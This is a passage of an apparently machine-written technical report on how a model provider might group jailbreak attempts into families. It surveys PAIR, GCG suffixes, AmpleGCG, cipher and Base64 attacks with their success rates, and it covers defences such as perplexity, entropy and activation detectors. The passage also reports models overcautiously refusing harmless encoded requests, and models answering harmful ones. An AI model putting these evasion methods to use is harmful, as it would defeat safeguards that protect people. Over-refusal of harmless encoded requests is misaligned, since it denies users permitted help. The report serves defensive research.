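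Prompts from **runs with different goals** may share only their method, such as role play or an appeal to authority. Word overlap is high if the attacker model repeats its framing word for word. In the table, the bread prompt is much closer to the second draft than the third draft is, so a threshold of 0.4 would group the bread prompt with drafts from a different run and leave out the third draft, which belongs with them. If the model rewords its framing each time, word overlap should be close to zero. Embedding similarity should be lower than for runs with a shared goal, because tyres and bread are different subjects.

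### Measuring the variety of generated attacks

Researchers who build attacker models want varied attacks, because many versions of one trick reveal only one weakness. So they have developed measures of variety, which also indicate how easy the prompts are to group.

Self-BLEU measures word overlap within a set of prompts. For each prompt, it calculates roughly what share of the words or word sequences also appears in the other prompts, then averages the results. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses single words and reports 1 minus self-BLEU, so a higher score means more variety. In the puncture sentence from the first section, two of the 12 words, "a" and "to", also occur in the original tyre sentence, which gives an overlap of about 0.17. The overlap in three-word sequences is zero. Single-word overlap partly reflects small words that almost any two English prompts share, while overlap in longer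 sequences mainly reflects copied phrases. There seem to be no published self-BLEU scores for PAIR or TAP.

The other common measure is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of prompts in a set. Some studies report cosine distance instead, which is 1 minus the similarity. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that prompts with varied embeddings may still use the same style of attack.

The best figures for PAIR come from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which tested it on 159 harmful requests and six target models. The study compares PAIR with AutoDAN, which mutates jailbreaks written by people, and with its own method, WildTeaming, which combines tactics taken from real conversations. The researchers left out TAP to save computing time because they considered it very similar to PAIR. The ranges in the table show how results vary across the target models.

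| Attack method | Mean similarity, first five successes for one goal | Mean similarity, all successes | Distinct tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.79–0.80 | 0.53–0.54 | 26–30 |
| WildTeaming | 0.72–0.73 | 0.53 | 39–61 |
| AutoDAN | 0.96–0.97 | 0.95–0.97 | 36–40 |

With 159 goals, nearly all pairs in the "all successes" column have different goals. AutoDAN's similarity hardly changes between the two columns, as expected for prompts that keep most of a long template. PAIR's similarity falls from about 0.8 to 0.53, so embeddings seem to group its prompts by goal rather than by method. WildTeaming's prompts show the same pattern and the same average across goals, so a score of 0.53 does not indicate that PAIR wrote both prompts.

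The gap between 0.8 and 0.53 is promising for a provider that wants to collect all the attempts at one goal, but averages don't show how often a threshold between them would fail. Two different goals in the same field, such as two kinds of fraud, could score well above 0.53. Harmless questions on the same subject could too, which would lower precision. The first column also combines attempts from the same run and from parallel runs, so it can't show whether successive drafts are more alike.

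### Do these prompts have near-duplicates?

Whether model-written jailbreaks have near-duplicates depends on the similarity cutoff. *WildTeaming at Scale* counts two successful attacks as different only if their similarity is below 0.75. PAIR's average similarity between successful attacks on the same goal is above that, so its typical pair of successes is a repeat by this standard. Against GPT-4, PAIR found at least one jailbreak for 79% of requests, but its success rate averaged 45% across targets of one to five different jailbreaks within 30 attempts.

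Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, got a different result with a stricter cutoff, counting attacks on the same goal as near-duplicates only if their similarity was above 0.95. Before it was trained as an attacker, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters produced between 0% and 4.5% near-duplicates. It wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests without seeing the target's replies, much like the first attempts in parallel PAIR runs. By this standard, the claim is nearly true for an attacker model without such training.

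Tava then trained the attacker model in three separate experiments, rewarding it only when an attack worked. Tava also trained the target model to refuse the attacks that had succeeded. By the end, the attacker model's first attempt worked against the original target on 58–81% of requests, up from 0–4%. Near-duplicates had risen to 13–21%, and mean similarity for one goal from about 0.77 to 0.86.

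Part of this rise may be due to length, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the average distance between embeddings fell by about 30%, compared with 37% to 39% overall. In two of the experiments, the attacks became more varied before becoming less varied. Even at the end, most attacks had no near-duplicate at the 0.95 similarity cutoff, though Tava points out that paraphrases of one template can fall below it.

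An attacker model can be trained without its attacks becoming less varied. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) penalised a model when its attacks resembled earlier ones, and its successful attacks became more varied than those of the untrained model. The penalty slightly lowered the model's success rate on familiar kinds of request, raised it on others, and sometimes caused training to collapse.

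All these figures are for embeddings, and a provider that compares three-word sequences would probably find fewer matches. The 0.79 for PAIR and the 0.77 for Tava's untrained model come from different embedding models, so their closeness may be a coincidence.

### Stock framings

The attacker models in PAIR and TAP write new text but reuse a smaller set of tactics than forum users do. *WildTeaming at Scale* had GPT-4 list the tactics in sets of jailbreaks and merged tactics with similar definitions. It found 162 distinct tactics in 400 PAIR prompts, 149 in 398 TAP prompts, and 510 in the 666 forum jailbreaks from the early version of Shen and colleagues' collection. The forum set is less than twice as large as either of the others but has about three times as many tactics, even though many of its prompts are edited copies of one another.

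Some patterns in PAIR's jailbreaks come from the instructions its designers wrote for the attacker model. Those instructions suggest PAIR's most common tactic, which is to give the target model the opening words of a compliant answer. They also suggest role play, which Chao and colleagues found accounted for 82 of PAIR's 88 jailbreaks on Vicuna. When they removed the example prompts from the instructions, the jailbreaks became more direct and less creative. New instructions could produce different framings, so a provider that learns to recognise the published version of PAIR may miss a modified one.

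An attacker model can also settle on a framing without being told to. Tava's instructions neither described a strategy nor gave an example of one. Early in training, 14% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or as a hypothetical case, and by the end 63% did. The share at the last step varied between the three experiments, though, at 79%, 63% and 32%. These shares are approximate because an automated labeller chose the closest of seven descriptions for each attack.

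The same framing can also work on models from different companies. In *ADVERSA*, presenting one request as graduate-level research got an answer from both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first attempt. This is only one request, but it suggests that an attacker model can reuse a framing when it switches targets.

A shared framing helps a provider only if the provider can recognise it in new words. Word overlap and ordinary embeddings do not do this well, since PAIR's prompts for different goals are no more alike than WildTeaming's. A classifier trained on examples of a method might do better, and PAIR is among the attacks that *Rapid Response* tries to block after seeing one example. Many harmless prompts also ask for fiction or mention research, so matching on framing alone would produce many false alarms.

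Word matching could work much better for the provider of the attacker model than for the provider of the target. Each run of the published version of PAIR starts with one of three long sets of instructions, which barely change between runs except for the request. A provider that hosts the attacker model would therefore receive near-duplicates even when the prompts sent to the target look unrelated. But an attacker can avoid this by running an open model on private hardware, and Chao and colleagues and Mehrotra and colleagues both used open models as attackers.

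## Optimised suffixes that read as gibberish

PAIR and TAP reword a request, whereas a suffix attack leaves the request unchanged and adds text after it, often a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and scraps of code. A provider could try to group these prompts by the readable request or by the unreadable suffix.

### How the search works

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG looks for a suffix that makes the model more likely to open its answer by agreeing to the request. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a model that starts by agreeing will probably go on to fulfil the request.

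The search starts with a meaningless string and improves it one token at a time. Testing every possible replacement for every token would take too long, so the program makes a shortlist using the model's gradients, which estimate how much each replacement would help. It tests a random selection from the shortlist, keeps the best replacement and repeats.

Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, so attackers run the search on open models. The resulting suffixes sometimes work on closed models too. In 2023, GPT-3.5 answered 47% of harmful requests when one such suffix was added, while Claude 2 answered only about 2%.

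Separate searches end in different strings because of the random selection. If two searches make different replacements early on, their gradients are then computed from different strings and favour different changes. Nothing makes the searches converge, because any string that produces the right opening is good enough. Zou and colleagues ran the same search with two random seeds and got two different suffixes.

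Many different suffixes can also work for the same request. In *AmpleGCG*, Liao and Sun (2024) tested every candidate suffix that GCG tried during its search, instead of only the best one. On the version of Llama-2 they attacked, they found an average of more than 12,000 working suffixes per request, counting only requests that the model answered at least once.

### One suffix for many requests

GCG can also optimise a single suffix for several requests at once. Zou and colleagues optimised one for 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98% of those with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2.

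Attackers can reuse a universal suffix in the same way as "Do Anything Now", so the prompts that contain it are easy to group. A provider can search for the suffix if it knows the string, or otherwise notice that many prompts end in the same way.

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing. The New York Times (2023) reported that the companies could block the specific suffixes, but the researchers knew of no way to prevent all attacks of this kind. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the same point in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023), writing that there were "infinitely more where that came from".

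### A new suffix for every request

Word overlap fails to group prompts when the suffix changes every time. The table compares two harmless requests, "Please explain how to fix a flat bicycle tyre at home" and "Please explain how to bake rye bread in a gas oven", by their three-word sequences. Each suffix, where present, is 25 nonsense words.

| Requests | Suffixes | Shared / distinct sequences | Jaccard index |
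|---|---|---|---|
| Different | None | 2 / 16 | 0.13 |
| Different | Same | 25 / 43 | 0.58 |
| Same | Different | 9 / 59 | 0.15 |
| Different | Different | 2 / 66 | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a shared suffix puts the tyre and bread requests in one family. Even two copies of the tyre request fall into separate families if their suffixes differ, because most of the sequences in each prompt come from its suffix.

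In Liao and Sun's tests, GCG needed more than an hour of computing to produce a new suffix for a single request. They then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on working suffixes for 318 requests, and it could write 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds. With 200 attempts per request, at least one suffix worked on Llama-2 for 99 of 100 test requests. The success rate was only 6% to 12% on the version of GPT-4 available at the time.

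Liao and Sun also measured the average edit distance between suffixes. It was 28 among the candidates from GCG's searches for single requests, where each step changes only one token, and 51 among GCG's universal suffixes. It was 70 within AmpleGCG's sets of 200. None of AmpleGCG's suffixes matched any of the 192,000 single-request candidates from GCG.

Given these numbers, a list of known suffixes would be of little use against a generator. Grouping by wording may still work for some suffixes, since suffixes that differ as a whole can share fragments, and an average can hide some near-duplicates. Only about 11 of the 200 suffixes for each request worked on Llama-2, so an attacker would usually have to try several, and each attempt would repeat the request word for word.

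### Perplexity

If suffixes share no text, they may still share the property of being gibberish. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives each token based on the ones before it. If the logarithms of these probabilities average −3, the perplexity is e³, or about 20, which means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices between 20 equally likely tokens. An average of −9 gives a perplexity of about 8,100.

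A long readable request can hide a strange ending because perplexity averages over the whole prompt. For example, if 75 tokens have an average log-probability of −3 and another 25 average −9, the overall average is −4.5, which gives a perplexity of only 90. Windowed perplexity avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately and using the highest score.

### Two filters from 2023

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GCG to produce 1,407 prompts for 67 harmful goals and measured the prompts' perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model (*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*). Nearly 90% scored above 1,000, and all scored above 200 except some failed outputs that the researchers set aside.

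They also scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Most of those in proper English had low perplexity, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Single words and short phrases typically scored high, especially if they contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

Since suffix attacks are fairly long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. It caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks in the test set and raised far fewer false alarms than a filter based on perplexity alone. However, it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were similar in perplexity to ordinary text.

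Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters on five open models. The filters flagged only text with a higher perplexity than any prompt in a set of plain harmful requests. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the ordinary filter, and none passed the windowed one.

The filters also flagged an average of 6% and 9% of normal instructions, respectively. The rate varied widely by model, from about 2% to 16% for the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to reject that many harmless prompts. They suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences or using the flags to help identify malicious users, which would be closer to grouping than to blocking.

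False alarms are less of a problem when a filter checks only one kind of text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of a perplexity filter on emails, some containing hidden instructions for Google's Gemini models. The filter caught 68% to 90% of the gibberish attacks while flagging at most 1% of harmless emails. The paper notes that code, web addresses and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity, so a threshold chosen for one subject may not suit another.

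### Strange but harmless, readable but harmful

Unusual text has high perplexity regardless of its meaning, so a single typo can give a harmless sentence a score typical of a GCG prompt. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, in which "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has one of 237, but "This film is goodd" has one of 1,045.

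Readable jailbreaks, by contrast, can pass a perplexity filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran such a filter on 3,000 records of readable jailbreaks at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of them at any threshold, although 346 of the attacks had succeeded.

Optimised suffixes can also be readable. Jain and colleagues found that GCG could rarely make a suffix both effective and ordinary-looking, but newer methods are better at this. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) collected 1,012 prompts from five suffix methods, including 200 from GCG. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity to the more readable attacks.

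They report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. On Llama-2, perplexity scored 0.46. The researchers had matched the prompts by perplexity, so a result near 0.5 was to be expected. Perplexity would probably do better in ordinary traffic.

Their own detector scored 0.88 on the same prompts. Instead of measuring how surprising each token is, it measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, known as entropy. The detector compares this with the typical level in the provider's standing instructions to the model and keeps a running total:

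Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

Zₜ measures how far the entropy at token t is above or below the typical level. In ordinary text, these deviations largely cancel out, so their running total keeps returning to zero. If a suffix raises the entropy for many tokens in a row, the total climbs until it triggers an alarm.

The detector can also estimate where the suffix starts by finding the last point where the total was zero. About 80% of its alarms fell inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. A provider that knows where the suffix starts can cut it off and group prompts by comparing the remaining requests.

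### A fingerprint of internal activity

A provider can examine what happens inside the model as it processes a prompt, instead of examining the text. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-examines the existing detector JBShield and then presents a new one that describes each prompt with 15 numbers.

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at every layer. Derya and Sunar averaged these activations over 100 harmful requests and over 100 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction associated with refusal. Earlier research had found that GCG suffixes work by suppressing the model's activations along this direction. The fingerprint records the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations of each of the last five tokens at three layers.

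The detector then measures how far the fingerprint is from what is normal for harmless requests and for harmful ones. It uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

In this formula, f is the prompt's fingerprint, μ is the average fingerprint of the harmless or harmful requests, and Σ describes how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. If a fingerprint had only one number, d would be how many standard deviations it was from the average. The detector uses the smaller of the two distances as its score, so a high score means the prompt resembles neither a normal harmless request nor a plain harmful one.

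Derya and Sunar tested the detector on 164 prompts with optimised suffixes, 100 harmless requests and 100 plain harmful ones. The median score was 7.1 for the suffix prompts and 2.7 for each of the other groups. The AUROC was 0.9946, meaning a suffix prompt scored higher than a prompt from the other two groups about 99.5% of the time. The detector caught all 164 suffix prompts when the threshold allowed 5% false alarms, and 133 of them (81%) when it allowed 1%.

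This is strong evidence that suffixes can leave a trace inside a model even when they share no words. But Derya and Sunar made the 164 suffixes themselves and designed the fingerprint after studying how such prompts affected the model. On 50 ordinary GCG prompts, the detector caught 88% at the 5% setting. All the tests used one model, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters.

### Families or one large class

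The detector was even better at catching some attacks that don't use suffixes. It flagged all 50 prompts in Zulu and all 50 in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols. It also flagged 58% of PAIR prompts. A high score therefore shows that a prompt is unusual, but not what kind of attack it is.

The 15 numbers contain more information than the score. Two prompts can be equally far from normal in different directions, so clustering the fingerprints might separate suffix prompts from Zulu and Base64 prompts. Derya and Sunar plotted only their own suffix prompts beside the harmless and harmful requests. The suffix prompts form a separate cluster, but the plot doesn't show how close other attacks would be to it.

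JBShield distinguishes between attack types by using a separate direction in the model's activity for each one. It caught 98% of the ordinary GCG prompts. But it needs 30 examples of each type, and the provider must already know which type to look for, so it can't discover new ones.

Grouping prompts by perplexity produces an even more mixed class. Alon and Kamfonas suggest that perplexity might also detect encoded messages, so the flagged prompts could include these as well as suffixes, code and typos. If one prompt in 10,000 had a gibberish suffix, a filter that caught all of these but also flagged 6% of other prompts would flag 100 attacks and about 60,000 harmless prompts out of a million. It would be useless for reviewers to treat all of them as one jailbreak family, but the flags could still help them choose which prompts to examine by other means.

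There is a better case for treating GCG suffixes as a single family defined by method. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces their effect to one mechanism inside the model. The suffix dominates the information that reaches the last few tokens before the answer begins, and suffixes that work on many different requests dominate it more strongly. Weakening this mechanism at least halved the success of the attacks, with little loss of quality elsewhere. One fix can reduce the effect of many suffixes that share no wording, but the shared mechanism doesn't show which prompts came from the same attacker or had the same goal.

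The readable part of the prompt is more useful for grouping by goal. Xin and colleagues tested content filters on AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write readable suffixes. Llama Guard flagged 95% of AdvPrompter's prompts aimed at two Llama models, compared with 67% to 75% of PAIR prompts aimed at the same models. This is probably because AdvPrompter leaves the harmful request in plain words, while PAIR disguises it.

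A provider could use the entropy detector to estimate where a suffix starts, remove everything from that point on, and group what remains by word overlap or embeddings. In the tyre example, this would raise the Jaccard index from 0.15 to 1. But an error of a few tokens would leave some gibberish attached or cut off the end of the request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested how well their method detects and locates suffixes, but did not try grouping the requests that remain.

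## Ciphers and other encodings

An encoding replaces the words of a request with text that most people can't read, whereas a gibberish suffix leaves the request in plain words. Some encodings are public standards, such as Base64 and Morse code. Others are ciphers, which replace or rearrange letters by a rule. Attackers can only use an encoding that the target model can already interpret or can learn to interpret from the prompt.

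### Why encoded requests get answers

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attribute encoded jailbreaks to mismatched generalization. A language model first learns from a huge and varied collection of text, which includes some Base64. Its developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples, probably nearly all in ordinary language. The model may therefore be able to follow requests in Base64 without having learned to refuse harmful ones.

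Wei and colleagues tested Base64 on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests when they were in plain language, and Claude v1.3 answered none. When the requests were in Base64 and asked for a reply in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, answered only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its replies were off topic or showed that it hadn't understood.

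The GPT-3.5 result fits the explanation, since an encoded prompt can't get a harmful answer from a model that can't decode it. It also suggests that a more capable model can be more vulnerable. However, Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data, so their evidence for mismatched generalization is indirect.

### CipherChat and bijection learning

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced CipherChat, a method for holding a whole conversation in cipher. The prompt contains an instruction to use a particular cipher, an explanation of it and three encoded examples, followed by the encoded request. A program then decodes the reply.

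GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 55% of English requests about crime when they were written in Morse code, 68% in ASCII (the numbers computers use for characters) and 73% in a Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It gave none when the requests were not encoded. GPT-3.5 produced usable replies only in ASCII. Yuan and colleagues also tried random alphabets of their own, but these didn't work even with more than ten examples.

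Random alphabets did work a year later, in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024), which describes an attack that draws a new cipher for every attempt. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, so no two letters share a replacement. The prompt explains the cipher, gives ten sample translations and ends with the encoded request. Within 20 attempts per request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 86.3% of 320 harmful requests, compared with 20.9% for eleven older encodings combined.

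The attack worked best with ciphers of medium difficulty. The models often refused requests in easy ciphers and wrote nonsense in very hard ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that translating uses up capacity the model needs to recognise harm, which they call computational overload. Their evidence is that the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell as the ciphers became harder. This shows that ciphers are demanding, but not that the demand causes refusals to fail.

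Mismatched generalization explains Base64 attacks better than it explains random ciphers, because a cipher invented for one attempt was in neither the original training text nor the refusal examples. But the general ability to learn a cipher from examples comes from the original training, and refusal training may not cover the use of that ability, so mismatched generalization may still be part of the explanation.

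### Results on newer models

Simple encodings rarely jailbreak small open models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 0% to 1.5% for Base64 on five such models, and 0% for ROT13, a Caesar cipher that moves each letter 13 places. This is partly because many small models can't read these encodings. None of the models tested in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) could decode ROT13.

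The figures also depend on the scoring. That study counted about 21% of replies to Base64 requests as harmful for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, while *Fail-Closed Alignment* reports 1.5% for a model of the same family and size. Other disguises may work better than these two encodings. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that obfuscation, which includes ciphers and unusual characters, was one of the most consistently effective attacks it tried on seven models.

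More capable models can read many more encodings. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured how well Claude models answered harmless biology questions put through 28 jailbreaks, most of them ciphers. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33% of its normal accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost about 8%. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

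A provider's other safeguards can still block an attack written in a cipher that the model can read. When the researchers applied the jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests, Anthropic's deployed classifier blocked nearly every attempt for most of the jailbreaks. Some complex ciphers got 52% to 92% of requests past it, depending on the model, but they also reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a third.

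Encoded text can also reach a model through a web page. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a researcher at the security company Adversa showed that encrypted instructions could get past the safeguards of Grok and Gemini.

### What encoding does to similarity

Suppose someone encodes "Please explain how to fix a flat bicycle tyre at home" with a cipher that replaces each letter with another. The result shares no three-word sequence with the original, so the Jaccard index is 0. Edit distance is little better, because all 43 letters may have changed, leaving only the spaces sure to match.

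Word matching still works among prompts that use the same cipher. Each word always turns into the same string, so the versions ending in "home" and "work" keep their index of 0.8 after encoding. If many people use one cipher, a provider can group their prompts as if they were in an unfamiliar language. This fails when every attempt uses a new cipher, as in bijection learning.

Base64 behaves differently because it also encodes the spaces. The tyre sentence becomes an unbroken 72-character string, which a word matcher treats as a single word. Edit distance can still help, since the "home" and "work" versions share their first 65 characters. But Base64 converts characters in groups of three, so removing "Please" and the space after it shifts the grouping and changes nearly the whole string.

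There seem to be no published measurements of how embeddings handle encoded text. An embedding model would have to decode the encoded tyre sentence to place it near the original, and these models are often much smaller than the chatbots under attack. A model that can't decode Base64 might place all Base64 strings close together, whether they are about tyres or bread. Its embeddings would then group prompts by encoding method rather than by goal.

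### Matching letter patterns

A letter-for-letter cipher hides the words but keeps their lengths, so the tyre sentence has word lengths 6-7-3-2-3-1-4-7-4-2-4 whichever letters the cipher uses. The cipher also keeps the pattern of repeated letters, because every "e" in the original becomes the same new letter.

A program can use this by numbering letters in the order they first appear. "Please explain" becomes 1-2-3-4-5-3 3-6-1-2-4-7-8, where every "e" is a 3. Every letter-for-letter encoding of the sentence produces the same numbers as the plain sentence, so a provider could link encoded attempts to one another and to an earlier attempt in plain language.

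Numbering the whole text works only for exact copies, because removing "Please" changes the number of every remaining letter. To allow for small edits, the program can restart the numbering in each three-word sequence and calculate the Jaccard index from the resulting patterns.

| Requests | Ciphers | Jaccard index, words | Jaccard index, letter patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the tyre sentence | Same | 1 | 1 |
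| Two copies of the tyre sentence | Different | 0 | 1 |
| Versions ending in "home" and "work" | Same | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Versions ending in "home" and "work" | Different | 0 | 0.8 |
| Tyre sentence and rye bread sentence | Different | 0 | 0.13 |

Comparing letter patterns gives exactly the same similarity as comparing the plain sentences. The 0.13 in the last row comes from "Please explain how to", which both sentences contain.

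This is only an illustration, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on jailbreaks. Short sequences would also produce some false matches. For example, "to fix a" and "to buy a" have the same pattern because neither repeats a letter. Longer sequences would produce fewer false matches.

In principle, the method works on bijection learning, even when the cipher replaces letters with numbers, as long as the program can detect where each replacement ends. Twenty attempts at one request, each using a different cipher, would then have the same pattern.

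The method doesn't cover Base64, in which the same letter can look different depending on its position and its neighbours. It also doesn't cover ciphers that rearrange letters, change their rule partway through or replace whole words. Leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking digits, can break the pattern by turning two letters into the same digit. The version in *Broken-Token* (2025) writes both "i" and "l" as 1, and the tyre sentence contains both letters. Rewording a request before encoding it also changes the pattern, so the method can't match prompts that share only a goal.

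### Instructions around the encoded text

Many encoded prompts contain readable instructions for handling the encoded part. All the cipher jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* place the encoded question in a fixed template. If people reuse a template, a provider can group their prompts by its wording, even when the ciphers differ.

This works better when the template is longer. If two copies of the tyre sentence in different ciphers follow the same 30-word explanation, the prompts share 28 of 50 three-word sequences, for an index of 0.56. With a ten-word explanation, they share 8 of 30, for an index of 0.27.

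Bijection learning produces much longer prompts, of roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens. Each prompt includes the same ten English samples with encoded translations that change with the cipher. If the English and encoded halves have the same number of words, two such prompts have an index of only about a third, below a threshold of 0.5. But searching for long shared passages would easily link them, as would removing the encoded text before the comparison.

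Leaving out the readable instructions can make an encoded attack less effective. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 16% of requests sent only as Base64 and Claude answered 3%, both well below the rates with instructions. In CipherChat, removing the opening instructions lowered GPT-4's rate of unsafe answers from 73% to 53% for the Caesar cipher, but raised it from 55% to 61% for Morse code.

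Those instructions could work even without a cipher. Yuan and colleagues also tested SelfCipher, in which they told GPT-4 that the conversation was in cipher but wrote everything in plain English. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 71% of the crime requests. A provider could group these prompts by ordinary word matching, because nothing in them is encoded.

Prompts that share a template can be grouped by method, but their goals stay hidden in the encoded part. If an attacker has a model rewrite the template for each attempt, the prompts no longer share wording, which is the same problem that PAIR and TAP pose. Newer models can already read more encodings, so they may also need less explanation in the template.

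### Decoding before comparison

The most direct way to group encoded prompts is to decode them first. A simple program can turn Base64, Morse code or ROT13 back into the exact original text. All the usual measures then work, and two encoded copies of the tyre sentence have a Jaccard index of 1 after decoding.

The provider first has to find the encoded prompts before it can decode them. *Broken-Token* does this by counting characters per token. Common words often have a token of their own, while encoded text breaks into many short tokens. In tests on 19,816 prompts with one model's tokenizer, the averages for plain and encoded text were roughly three or more standard deviations apart for all five encodings.

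An unknown cipher is harder to decode. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that models could decode schemes that are common in their training text, but not arbitrary letter substitutions. In *Rashid* (2026), a model trying to decipher text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French consistently guessed that the original language was English. Combining a cipher with a translation could therefore make decoding much less reliable.

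Unlike the prompts in these tests, jailbreak prompts usually contain the key to the cipher or enough examples to work it out, because an attacker who invents a cipher has to explain it to the target model. A provider could therefore have the target model, or one equally capable, translate the request without answering it. This takes an extra model call, so it makes sense only for prompts that look encoded. Replies may be in cipher as well, which is one reason *Constitutional Classifiers++* judges each answer together with the conversation before it.

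Asking a model to decode a prompt can also lose information. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on requests disguised in 11 ways, including Base64, program code and text inside images. The target model copied out any text in an image and restated the request in plain language. A guard model (a classifier that screens prompts before the target sees them) then judged the restated version.

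For requests inside images, the copied text kept about 80% of the original request's main words, but the restated version kept only 40%. To group prompts, a provider should therefore ask for a literal translation, not a summary. Otherwise, two copies of one encoded request could come back in different words, and word matching would not link them.

Program code was harder to handle. The guard models blocked 97% of harmful requests in plain language but 43% of the same requests written as code, and only 18% to 27% after the code was decoded. Decoding had apparently removed details that the guards relied on, and a grouping algorithm could miss those details too. Keeping both the encoded and decoded versions lets the provider compare the original templates as well as the requests.

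### Guard models and harmless encoded text

A guard model that can't read an encoding may miss the harm in it or flag everything that looks strange. Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards should be as capable as the model they protect, because a weaker filter can't detect harm in text it can't decode. Huang and colleagues tested this using three guard models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without a guard, Claude answered 73.8% of the harmful requests within six attempts.

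| Guard model | Effect on attack success rate | Harmless encoded requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Down 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to near zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 points | 0% |

As a guard, Haiku stopped the attack only by blocking almost everything in cipher. Sonnet raised no false alarms but missed most of the attacks, so using a guard as capable as the target model wasn't enough. Huang and colleagues asked the guards to judge the conversation in its encoded form, and a guard that had to write out a translation first might have done better.

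The models under attack can make the same mistake as Haiku. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced the letters in harmful and harmless requests with look-alike characters and sent them to four open models. The models refused 91% to 99% of the harmful requests but also 30% to 99% of the harmless ones, and one model refused 99% of both. In plain text, the models refused 1% to 16% of the harmless requests.

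Zhang and colleagues also put ordinary text in the same template. The template explained most of the problem on two models, while the characters explained it on a third. The choice of encoding also matters. With bold mathematical letters, one model refused 86% of harmful requests and only 9% of harmless ones. Tests of encoded attacks usually leave out harmless text, so their refusal rates don't show whether a model recognised the harm or just the format.

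Altered characters can make models both miss abusive messages and flag harmless ones. In *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), which covers 12 models, changing the shapes of Chinese characters raised the rate of missed abusive messages by 7.5 percentage points and the rate of false alarms on harmless messages by 5.6 points.

Programmers also use encoded text routinely. *SkillGate* (2026), a scanner for instruction files that coding assistants use, wrongly flagged about 17 of 1,500 harmless files (about 1%), mostly because of Base64 in code examples and documentation. Even at that low rate, a provider with many programmers among its users could collect a large cluster of mostly harmless "Base64 prompts". Decoding the prompts before grouping them would let reviewers tell a program's sample data from a hidden request.

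## Translation into languages with little training data

Translating a request replaces every word, as a cipher does, but the result is ordinary language that a translation program can usually turn back into English. Some translated requests get harmful answers because a model understands more languages than its safety training covered, another case of mismatched generalization.

### Low-resource languages

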